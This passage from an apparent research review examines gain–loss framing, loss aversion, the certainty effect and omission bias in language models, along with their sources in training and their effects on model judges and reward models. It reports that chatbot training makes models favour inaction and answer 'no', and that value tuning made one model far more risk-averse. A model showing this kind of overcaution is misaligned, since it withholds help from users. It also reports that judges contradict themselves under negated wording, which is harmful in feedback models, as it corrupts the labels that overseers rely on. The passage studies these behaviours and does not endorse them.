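Ge and colleagues tested more recent models with both gains and losses. The models that reason before they answer (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much as someone maximising expected payoff would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.14 for people. Switching from gains to losses hardly affected the reasoning models' consistency, but the conversational models were less consistent than people.

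The comparison with people needs care, because the loss versions do not redescribe the same outcomes. One gain version offers an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 dollars or a sure 3,500. The loss version offers an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500. The measure of consistency is

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share of choices that go to a particular option. A chooser therefore scores well by reversing the choice when the signs reverse. The table applies the formula to four imaginary choosers.

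| Chooser | Takes the gamble with gains | Takes the gamble with losses | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Follows prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |

People can score well on this measure even if they choose exactly as prospect theory predicts. The researchers also pooled all 360 participants, so an evenly divided group would score well too. A conversational model can score badly because it avoids risk with both gains and losses, or because it tends to choose whichever option comes first. The finding that conversational models are more sensitive to framing than people are therefore does not mean that they show the human framing effect more strongly.

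The result for reasoning models is better supported because their choices also matched expected payoffs. The math-trained or reasoning versions of several open models, including Qwen2.5 7B, chose more like a payoff maximiser than their conversational versions did. Asking for a one-sentence reason also made most models choose more like a payoff maximiser, while asking for a mathematical reason often partly reversed this shift in conversational models. The prompts asked for the choice and the reason together, so the experiment cannot show whether reasons help only when they come before the choice.

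### Stories with equal expected values

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested models on choices between options with the same expected value, so calculating it could not determine the choice. The scenarios were newly written, and the models could not have memorised them. The models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. Each scenario offered a sure half point, an even chance of one point, or a 25 percent chance of two points, with points representing things like market share or territory.

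Payne scored the three options 0, 1 and 2 for risk and subtracted the average score in the gain version from that in the loss version. A positive result means the model took more risk when facing losses, as people tend to. The largest possible difference is 2.

| Scenario | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 |
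| Trade route | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 |

In the championship game, the models chose an all-out attack in 86 percent of the loss versions and in fewer than 1 percent of the gain versions. However, the two versions describe different situations. The score is tied with two minutes left in the gain version, and the team is 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach who wants the title has good reason to prefer a small, certain lead when the game is tied and to take chances when far behind. GPT-4o's explanation for attacking mentioned the deficit. The career scenario has a similar problem, because only the loss version describes layoffs and a declining industry, which make a guaranteed job more attractive.

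These experiments are therefore better evidence about how context affects models' choices than about how equivalent descriptions do. Payne uses "frame" in this wider sense and concludes that the subject of a story matters more than whether it involves gains or losses. Translating the border dispute into French also changed the effect, from +0.43 to +0.12 for GPT-4o and from +0.24 to −0.16 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

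Extended reasoning did not consistently prevent framing effects. In the military scenarios, o3 worked out that the expected values were equal about 85 percent of the time, yet its choices still changed with the version of the scenario. The effect disappeared when GPT-4o and o3 received the problem as mathematics without a story. They rated the options equally good in nearly every run, and when they had to pick one, they always took the sure option. However, the problem shown in o3's published answers includes a linear value function, which makes indifference correct by definition. The mathematical version therefore removes the story and also specifies risk neutrality.

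### Movement against the human direction

The experiments so far mostly test whether models behave like people. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, also measured shifts in the opposite direction from the human bias. The vignettes came from a benchmark of managerial decisions in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), who selected 30 biases largely by how often management publications discuss them. Each vignette has a control version and a treatment version, which adds something meant to trigger the bias. The model answers on a scale with 7 or 11 options.

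Kraishan selected five vignettes for each of six biases and gave them to seven models, in 12,350 calls. The score for a vignette is the change in the average answer between its two versions, divided by the length of the scale. The score is positive if the average moves in the direction the manipulation moves most people, and negative if it moves the other way. For example, a shift of two options on an 11-option scale has a size of 2/10, so it scores +0.2 or −0.2 depending on its direction.

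| Bias | Mean score | Reliable after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (estimates drift towards a number in the prompt) | +0.163 | Yes |
| Availability (what comes easily to mind seems likelier) | −0.035 | No |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting because of past investment) | −0.070 | No |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for an existing view) | −0.139 | No |
| Framing | −0.336 | Yes |
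| Loss aversion | −0.586 | No |

The framing score was negative in all seven models. The change was more than three options on an 11-option scale. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans. Asking a model to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, which was just short of statistical significance.

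Loss aversion has the largest score but also the least certain. Its interval runs from −0.914 to +0.031 because the five vignettes gave very different results. Kraishan suggests that someone who maximises expected value would also score below zero on them. If so, the control and treatment versions differ in something relevant to the decision, and a negative score may reflect correct choices. This would fit with the fitted λ values near 1.

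The reversal of framing is harder to explain. No people answered these vignettes in the experiment, so the expected human direction comes from a setting in the benchmark. If that setting is unsuitable for the framing vignettes, every model would look reversed. Alternatively, the seven models, from four developers, might share a tendency to overcorrect, perhaps because of similar training. The benchmark's creators had reported biases in the human direction across their own models. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases, including framing, and likewise found answers consistent with human biases in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. These percentages count answers that fit a bias and do not show how often the manipulation pushed a model the opposite way. A human control group for the framing vignettes would help decide between the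 explanations.

Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Their average bias score, ignoring direction, was 0.031 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. That average covers all six biases, and only five of the 30 vignettes concern framing. The experiment also provides little evidence about long deliberation, because GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens per answer whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged no more than 620.

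### Newer tests with equivalent wordings

Two studies from late 2026 are closer to the original idea of a framing effect because they keep the facts fixed and change only the description. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four versions of a well-known type of problem. In one, the options for a response program are saving 200 of 600 people for certain or a one-in-three chance of saving all of them. The mirrored version describes the same options as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies.

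Like people, all six models chose the safe option more often in the gain versions than in the loss versions. GPT-4.1 chose it in 100 percent of the gain versions and 38 percent of the loss versions. The gap between the two percentages ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered without a reasoning step. In a comparison group of 198 students, the gap was 19 points among decisions made with little or no extra information. This comparison is rough because the students saw gains and losses in different stories and always saw the gains first.

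The researchers also let the models read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. Two cards reduced the gap in every model, but with four cards GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger than with none. Most of the cards contained points against the gamble, and most models already chose the safe option nearly every time under the gain wording. The cards could therefore have narrowed the gap simply by making the safe option more attractive under the loss wording.

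Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked models for recommendations instead of choices between a sure thing and a gamble. The 240 scenarios covered topics such as medical treatments, investments and legal claims. Paired prompts expressed the same odds differently, for example as a 60 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance of not succeeding. The seven models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

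The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4 percent of cases. Only 0.6 percent were outright switches between yes and no. The most common change was from uncertain under the gain wording to no under the loss wording, followed by yes to uncertain. These two made up 92 percent of all changes, so the loss wording mostly made recommendations less favourable to the proposal. Similarly, mortality figures made surgery less attractive in McNeil's cancer study. Repeated answers to the same wording differed much less, so randomness does not explain the effect.

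Framing changed GPT-4o-mini's recommendations in 63 percent of cases, GPT-5's in 33 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 23 percent each. The models also rated proposals as riskier under the loss wording, especially when the chance of success was low. The ratings differed by an average of 0.54 points on a five-point scale when that chance was 20 percent, and by 0.11 points when it was 80 percent. In a follow-up test with three of the models, restating the probability in a standard form cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34 to 7 percent. Bini and colleagues got a much smaller improvement by asking models to be rational, although the tasks and models differ.

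Wording can also affect models' choices when it doesn't contrast gains with losses. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a voting dilemma. Anyone who picks option A survives, while those who pick B die unless about half or more of the voters pick it too. Models picked B 4.3 percent of the time when the prompt described the danger to the individual, and 68.8 percent of the time when it stressed that everyone would survive if most people picked B. The difference was about 25 points for models with visible reasoning switched on and 76 points for those without it. The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

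### Why the findings differ

Differences between model generations cannot explain all the disagreements, because some models gave conflicting results across studies. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed expected payoffs in the experiment by Ge and colleagues, but their answers changed with the framing of Kraishan's vignettes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also followed expected payoffs, yet changed its advice in 33 percent of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested. The table compares the tasks.

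| Study | What changes between versions | Can a calculation settle the answer? | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues (opening pair) | Description only | No, expected values are equal | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o |
| Ge and colleagues | Gains become losses | Yes, expected values differ | GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Payne | Description and situation | No, expected values are equal | o3, Claude Sonnet 4 |
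| Chandramouli and Gernand | Description only | No, expected values are equal when the odds are exact | GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Zhang and colleagues | Description only | No, the advice requires judgment | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Kraishan | A manipulation in a managerial story | Mostly no | GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 |

The most likely explanation is that reasoning models resist framing when a calculation identifies the better option. In one pair of options used by Ge and colleagues, the expected values differ by only 36 cents, but a model that calculates them can still identify the better option. Expected values don't help when the options are tied, and they rarely settle whether someone should accept a treatment or pursue a legal claim, so the wording can affect the answer more in these cases. But a tie alone does not produce the framing effect, because GPT-4o and o3 always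 took the sure option when Payne removed the story. Much of the open-ended advice that feedback models compare has no single computable answer, so the tests with tied options and judgments are more relevant to them.

Some of the conflict also comes from confusing sensitivity with direction. Sensitivity is how far a model's answers move in either direction when the wording changes, while a human-like bias requires movement in the human direction. Suppose a model scores +0.3 on one vignette and −0.3 on another. Its average of zero looks unbiased, although the wording moved both answers by the same amount. The models Payne tested came close to this, taking more risk under losses in the championship game and less in the career scenario. A study that reports only agreement with the human pattern would miss half of such changes.

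A feedback model whose judgments change with the wording would give inconsistent preference labels to equivalent questions, but it could pass on a human framing effect only if its judgments shifted in the same direction as people's. Kraishan tested only five framing vignettes, so the results show that models were sensitive to those vignettes, but not that they generally reverse the human effect. The studies by Chandramouli and Gernand and by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence on direction because only the description changes, and both found shifts in the human direction.

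None of these tests of gain and loss framing covers the leading models of late 2026. They also reveal little about reasoning models, because Chandramouli and Gernand switched reasoning off where they could, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask models to choose between a sure option and a gamble. Researchers could give a current reasoning model the 600-person problem in both wordings, once with options of equal expected value and once with a slightly better gamble. This would show whether calculation protects the model from framing effects.

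## Whether the biases come from pretraining or from later training

A language model could acquire a choice bias during pretraining, when it learns to predict human text that includes people's hesitations, regrets and bad bets. It could also acquire one during later training. This usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good answers, and continues with preference training, which uses the judgments of people or other models. A bias could also arise by chance, because random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, make two runs on the same data produce slightly different models.

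The source of the biases affects whether to use a base model or an assistant trained on human feedback as the feedback model. If the biases come from human text in pretraining, both kinds of model probably have them, and so does any policy built on the same base model, even before it is trained on feedback labels. If they come from preference training, a base model may give less biased feedback.

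### Base models compared with their tuned versions

The first evidence pointed to later training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested base models and their tuned versions for three biases. The one closest to prospect theory is the certainty effect, people's tendency to give up expected value for a sure thing. A typical test has two versions:

- In the control version, the model chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000.
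- In the treatment version, it chooses between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain.

The treatment version multiplies both probabilities by four, so under expected utility theory a chooser who prefers the $4,000 gamble in one version should prefer it in the other. Prospect theory predicts a switch. With the 1992 median parameters, the $4,000 gamble is worth roughly 15 percent more than the alternative in the control version and 22 percent less in the treatment version. The weighting function causes the reversal because it gives an 80 percent chance a weight of only 0.61 and certainty a weight of 1.

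The bias score is the share of $3,000 choices in the treatment version minus the share in the control version. A positive score means a bias in the human direction, as with Kraishan's scores.

| Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning | With human feedback as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | not tested |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | not tested |

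All the increases except T5's were statistically significant. Tuned models were also more likely to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable. Results were mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior third product changes the choice between the other two.

However, a base model's score near zero is hard to interpret. The base models tended to respond to a question with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of reading a reply. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were, so the test could hardly detect a bias that depends on their content.

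Base Mistral's results suggest that tuning sometimes reveals a bias the base model already has. When the researchers first showed it a few unrelated examples of the question format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. But the tuned version's score also rose with examples, and the other base models' scores stayed low.

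Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object more generally to such comparisons. A base model learns to continue text plausibly, and plausible text includes wrong answers. A textbook, for example, may present a common mistake and then explain it. A base model that continues a question with the mistake is doing what it was trained to do, so its errors don't show how it would reason if it were trying to answer correctly. Tuned models learn to answer correctly and helpfully, so the same test measures something different in the two kinds of model.

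The objection is weaker for feedback models, because when a base model is the judge, any lean in its answer probabilities affects the labels, even if the lean doesn't come from reasoning. But Mistral's jump from 0.03 to 0.31 shows that the lean can depend heavily on the prompt's format. A low score on a bare question is therefore weak evidence that the model's labels will be free of the lean in another format.

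### Swapping the instruction data

Comparing one base model with one tuned version cannot separate the effects of the base model, the tuning data and chance. To separate these effects, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky designed an experiment they call cross-tuning (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025). They chose two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, partly because instruction tuning had moved their certainty scores in opposite directions, from 0.00 to −0.13 for OLMo and from 0.09 to 0.17 for T5.

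Each model had its own instruction dataset. OLMo's was Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's was Flan, which turns more than a thousand language-processing tasks into instructions and answers. The researchers trained each base model on each dataset separately. They ran all four combinations with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, producing twelve models.

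They then scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. A model's 32 scores form its bias profile. Profiles should be similar among models that share a dataset if the instruction data creates the biases, and among models that share a base model if pretraining creates them.

The profiles grouped more closely by base model than by dataset. The researchers used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other one. It was 0.104 for groups with the same base model, 0.028 for groups with the same dataset and 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that was not given the models' origins also sorted more detailed profiles into two groups, which matched the base models with two exceptions. Six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed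 the same pattern.

A silhouette score of 0.104 is close to zero, so these groups still overlap considerably. The average distance between profiles was 1.18 for models with the same base and 1.33 for models with different bases. The base model was thus the stronger of the two influences, but it left much of the variation unexplained.

Some of that variation was due to the random seed. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 had certainty scores of −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, so changing only the seed could reverse the direction of the bias. Averaging over seeds gave more stable scores, although the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Researchers who train one model once and measure its bias before and after could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the data.

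A profile of 32 biases can also hide differences between individual biases. The table gives the average scores for the three biases most relevant to prospect theory. The last two columns show how much each score changes on average with the base model and with the dataset.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Gap between base models | Gap between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
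| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The certainty effect and framing follow the base model, as the overall result would suggest, but loss aversion follows the dataset. All six models trained on Tulu-2 had positive scores for it, and five of the six trained on Flan had negative ones. Itzhak and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and a few of the 32 biases could follow the dataset by chance. The original OLMo scored −0.02, although its developers had also tuned it on Tulu-2. Kraishan's results also cast doubt on whether the benchmark's loss-aversion vignettes measure a bias at all. Still, the finding that biases come mainly from pretraining describes the biases taken together, and it may not hold for loss aversion.

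Kraishan found negative framing scores with the same benchmark. If the benchmark had the human direction wrong throughout, these older models should have scored negative too, but their scores were positive. Kraishan's five vignettes could still be unsuitable.

The experiment shows that something about the base model matters, but not that human text is the cause. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining the same architecture on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. They also saved computing power by training a relatively small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and by cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both measures could have weakened the influence of the finetuning data, although the Llama 2 and Mistral models had full training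 and gave the same result.

A bigger gap is that the controlled experiment used only instruction data, so none of its twelve models went through preference training, the stage most relevant to human and AI feedback. The models are also small and old, and developers now do far more training after pretraining. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, for example, reasoning training moved several open models closer to maximising expected payoffs.

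The two studies by Itzhak's group are compatible because they measure different things. The earlier one found that the level of a bias usually rises with tuning, and the later one found that the pattern across biases depends more on the base model. Both would be true if pretraining gives a model latent tendencies and tuning determines how strongly they appear in its answers. Itzhak's group favours this explanation in the 2025 paper, and base Mistral's rise from 0.03 to 0.31 fits it. A policy and a feedback model with the same base would then share many biases from the start. Reward models also keep traits of their base models, so a bias in the trained policy could have come from its own base model, the feedback model or the reward model.

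### Training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Instruction datasets such as Flan don't promote any particular attitude to risk. Training an assistant to follow certain values might, because a model that learns to avoid harm could also learn to avoid risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested this with about 180 questions and approved answers that illustrate helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The same three values appear in the shortest principle of *Constitutional AI*. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on the examples for each value separately and on all three sets together.

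They then asked each model to describe its attitude to risk as an investor. They also gave it 10 dollars and asked how much it would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling the investment or losing it all.

| Training | Most common description of itself | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three sets | Risk-loving (81%) | $6.98 |
| Harmlessness | Risk-neutral (100%) | $5.00 |
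| Helpfulness | Risk-neutral (99%) | $4.98 |
| Honesty | Risk-neutral (66%) | $4.62 |
| All three | Risk-averse (98%) | $1.82 |

The combined training had by far the largest effect. It also made the model more cautious when dividing money between American shares and government bonds. Given average returns from recessions, the combined model put 4 percent into shares, compared with 43 percent for the untrained model. Even when told to be risk-loving, the combined model invested only $0.99 of the $10.

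Ouyang and colleagues argue that the questions' content cannot fully explain the shift, because only the harmlessness questions were about risk. But the models trained on a single value invested about half the money, and the harmlessness model chose exactly 5 dollars every time. That could be a habit of giving moderate answers. With 100 or 500 dollars to invest, the three single-value models did not differ significantly from the untrained one, while the combined model still invested much less.

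The paper also lacks a comparison model trained on a similar number of neutral questions, and it reports one trained model for each set. Bias scores varied so much between seeds in the cross-tuning experiment that the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the drop from $6.98 to $1.82 is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

The investment question cannot distinguish greater risk aversion from greater loss aversion. Someone who invests x dollars ends up with 10 + x or 10 − x, which averages 10 whatever x is, so a person who cares only about expected value is indifferent to how much they invest. A person with a loss-aversion coefficient of λ = 2.25 and no curvature in their value function values each invested dollar at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2.25, or −0.625, and invests nothing. A person with no loss aversion whose utility is the square root of total wealth also invests nothing, because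 each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before.

A gamble without losses would distinguish risk aversion from loss aversion. Offered either a sure 5 dollars or an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing, the chooser with the square-root utility takes the sure money, while the loss-averse chooser is indifferent because neither option involves a loss. Ouyang and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their results show that training for these values can make a model more cautious, but not that it makes the model weigh losses more heavily. The distinction matters for labels because a risk-averse feedback model would prefer cautious advice even when every outcome is a gain, while a loss-averse one would do so only when the user could lose something.

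### Omission bias in chatbots

Caution can also mean doing nothing. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that this bias was stronger in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 than in people. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to the models and to 285 Americans. In the dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

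If the question is always whether to act, a model that tends to answer "no" will appear to favour inaction. The researchers therefore also used reworded versions in which "no" meant acting. The omission bias remained, but most models also had a bias toward answering "no", which people did not show. 404 Media gave the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked if it would leave the call to help and when asked if it would stay on the call instead of helping. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

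To find the source of the biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, but the base model did not. Neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. All three share the same pretraining, so pretraining alone cannot produce these biases, and the most likely cause is chatbot training.

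Chan and colleagues' objection applies to the base model, which may have shown no bias because it was not really answering the questions. Centaur's results weaken that objection, because the model had learned to respond to experiments like these and still did not show the biases. However, the comparison covers only one model family. Chatbot training usually combines instruction tuning with preference training, and the experiment does not show which of them is responsible for the biases.

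This finding is compatible with the cross-tuning result, which made pretraining the main influence, because the two experiments compared different things. The cross-tuning experiment compared different base models that had all gone through some instruction tuning, so the base model can account for most of the differences it found. Cheung's team compared versions of a single base model with different later training, so the base model can't account for any of the differences between them. The biases also differ, and a habit of answering "no" may be easier to train into a model than a tendency to misjudge probabilities.

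### Whether human feedback makes preferences more human

Bini and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback partly explains why large recent models gave human-like answers to questions about preferences. The best support for this comes from GPT-3, whose certainty score was 0.24 after instruction tuning and 0.67 in the version that also learned from human feedback. However, OpenAI did not publish the details of its training, so the two versions may differ in other ways. GPT-4 also learned from human feedback, but it scored 0.20 when shown one example first, while the GPT-3 version trained on human feedback scored 0.43 in the same test.

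Mistral reached 0.29 with instruction tuning alone, so such biases can arise without human feedback. People may still have influenced that result, because instruction datasets often contain human-written answers. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by training several copies of one instruction-tuned model on human preference labels and several on AI labels, then comparing them all with the starting model. Neither study by Itzhak's group ran this test.

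The λ values near 1 in newer chatbots also count against a strong version of the conjecture, in which training on human preferences makes models as loss-averse as people. Developers routinely train chatbots this way, so λ should be closer to 2 if that version were true. Human feedback might still add some loss aversion that reasoning training then removes, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

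The results on moral dilemmas more directly challenge the view that the biases come from pretraining. Chatbot training gave Llama 3.1 a stronger omission bias than people have, and a yes–no bias that people do not have. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from training models on "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot". Maier added that asking people to rate answers is not enough to detect such problems. A rater who sees one answer to one wording of a question cannot know that the model would contradict itself under another wording. A feedback model that compares answers to a single prompt has the same limitation.

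Maier's explanation also suggests why human feedback might not make a model choose as people do. Raters judge what an assistant should say to someone else rather than choosing for themselves. A person who would accept a favourable bet might still mark down a chatbot for recommending it to a stranger. Preference training could therefore make a model more cautious than the people who rated its answers.

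## Biases when a model judges answers or predicts what people prefer

In most of the experiments so far, a model chose for itself or advised someone. Researchers usually call the use of a language model to evaluate answers "LLM-as-a-judge", a term that also covers ranking chatbots against each other. A judge's verdicts have the same form as a feedback model's, so judges' faults are likely to appear in preference labels too. Judges have many faults, but few are biases that prospect theory describes.

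### Asking a question and its opposite

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested whether 14 model judges contradicted themselves. They asked each judge whether a text was toxic and, in a separate prompt, whether the same text was non-toxic. A judge that answered yes to both questions, or no to both, had contradicted itself. They used the same kind of paired questions for three other tasks, which were judging whether an answer was true, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a reply gave usable help with a forbidden goal (jailbreak detection). All the judges had to think step by step before answering.

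The table shows how often nine of the judges contradicted themselves. The last column is the percentage of all answers that were "yes", minus 50, so a positive number means the judge tends to agree.

| Judge | Truth | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean towards yes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6% | 7% | 3% | 7% | 6% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 11% | 2% | 5% | 6% | −1.4 |
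| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 7% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 8% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 5% | 3% | 7% | 8% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 41% | 7% | 23% | 24% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18% | 13% | 71% | 4% | 26% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85% | 63% | 45% | 45% | 60% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 80% | 34% | 92% | 66% | +0.2 |

A judge that answered at random would contradict itself half the time, and two of the smallest models contradicted themselves more often. Qwen 2.5 3B often answered no to both questions. The best judges contradicted themselves in about 6 percent of pairs, which is more than random variation between runs can explain. When Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the same prompt three times, its answers disagreed in only 0.8 percent of cases.

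All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while some Qwen models leaned each way. These leans are considerable among the contradictory pairs, but look small overall because most pairs contain no contradiction. The published rates imply that GPT-5 answered no to both questions in about 3.7 percent of pairs and yes to both in about 1 percent, while Llama 3.3 70B answered no to both in about 1.8 percent and yes to both in about 6.6 percent.

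A bias towards yes or no matters most when a feedback model scores answers one at a time. When asked whether an answer is harmful, a model that leans towards yes will mark down more answers than one that leans towards no. The bias would probably affect borderline answers most, because clearly safe and clearly dangerous answers should get the same verdict however the question is worded. This unevenness matters because only differences between rewards count in the Bradley–Terry model, so an equal shift for every answer would have no effect.

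One of GPT-5's contradictions shows how this happens. The reply under review described a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. When asked whether the reply gave concrete guidance towards that goal, GPT-5 answered yes, because it listed missions, weapons and a main character. When asked whether the reply avoided concrete guidance, GPT-5 also answered yes, because the description was generic. Both reasons are defensible, since the prompt doesn't define how much detail counts as concrete. GPT-5 interpreted "avoid" correctly, but it seems to have looked for evidence of whichever property the question named. The smallest models also contradicted themselves on grammar, where the standard is much clearer, and those contradictions look more like plain failures to handle negation.

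Hwang and colleagues say they use "framing" to refer to negation, not to gains and losses as Kahneman and Tversky did. Whether a sentence is grammatical involves no gains or losses, so prospect theory doesn't apply to these effects. The closest human parallel is acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they read, but it fits only some of the judges. The OpenAI models lean towards "no", which is closer to what Cheung and colleagues found in chatbots, but not in people, facing moral dilemmas.

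### The best and the worst thing ever

Reward models are also sensitive to the wording of a question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" They tested every token (a word or word fragment) in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 to 256,000 answers per model, then repeated the test with "worst" in place of "best".

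Christian and colleagues measured how steeply each model's scores changed with the emotional tone of words, using a list that rates English words from −5 to 5. For "best", the scores changed more steeply among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal. They compare this with an experiment in which people considered two holidays, one with striking attractions and striking drawbacks and the other unremarkable. People tended to pick the striking holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

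The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Choosing one of two holidays has the same outcome as cancelling the other, so people contradict themselves if their preference depends on which they are asked to do. But asking for the best thing ever and asking for the worst are different questions with different correct answers. To score answers to the first, a model has to distinguish "nice" from "wonderful", while "unpleasant" and "horrific" are both wrong. The reverse is true for the second. A scorer with no bias could therefore produce the same change in slope.

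A better sign of a fault is that the reward models did not treat "worst" as the opposite of "best". Some answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions, and many scored badly on both. The models also tended to give higher scores to common words. After the researchers controlled for emotional tone, this tendency was clear in eight of the ten models for "worst" but only two for "best". It resembles the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they meet often, but that effect isn't part of prospect theory.

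Christian and colleagues suggest that the models are more sensitive to positive words partly because of the usual labelling question. Annotators say which answer is better and hardly ever which is worse, so reward models may learn more about good answers than about harmful ones. A comparison with an online game in which thousands of people rank things and ideas fits this suggestion. The models' rankings agreed weakly with people's for the 100 items people ranked highest (a rank correlation of 0.19) and hardly at all for the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). But the game's players are not a representative sample, and nobody has compared a reward model trained on "which is better?" labels with one trained on "which is worse?" labels. The researchers also did not formally test the effect of wording on longer answers, which are the kind reward models score in training.

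### Principles worded positively or negatively

A constitution also contains questions for a feedback model, and its writers have to decide whether to ask for the most helpful answer or the least harmful one. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 185 principles drawn from Anthropic's constitution, public suggestions and psychological theories of values. A small model, Llama 3 8B, applied each principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had already picked the better of two answers. On average, the model's choice matched the human one 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

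Positively worded principles matched people's choices more often than negatively worded ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. The odds of a match were 27 percent higher, but the increase in the match rate is smaller. For example, if a negative principle matches people's choices 55 percent of the time, its odds are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, or a match rate of about 61 percent.

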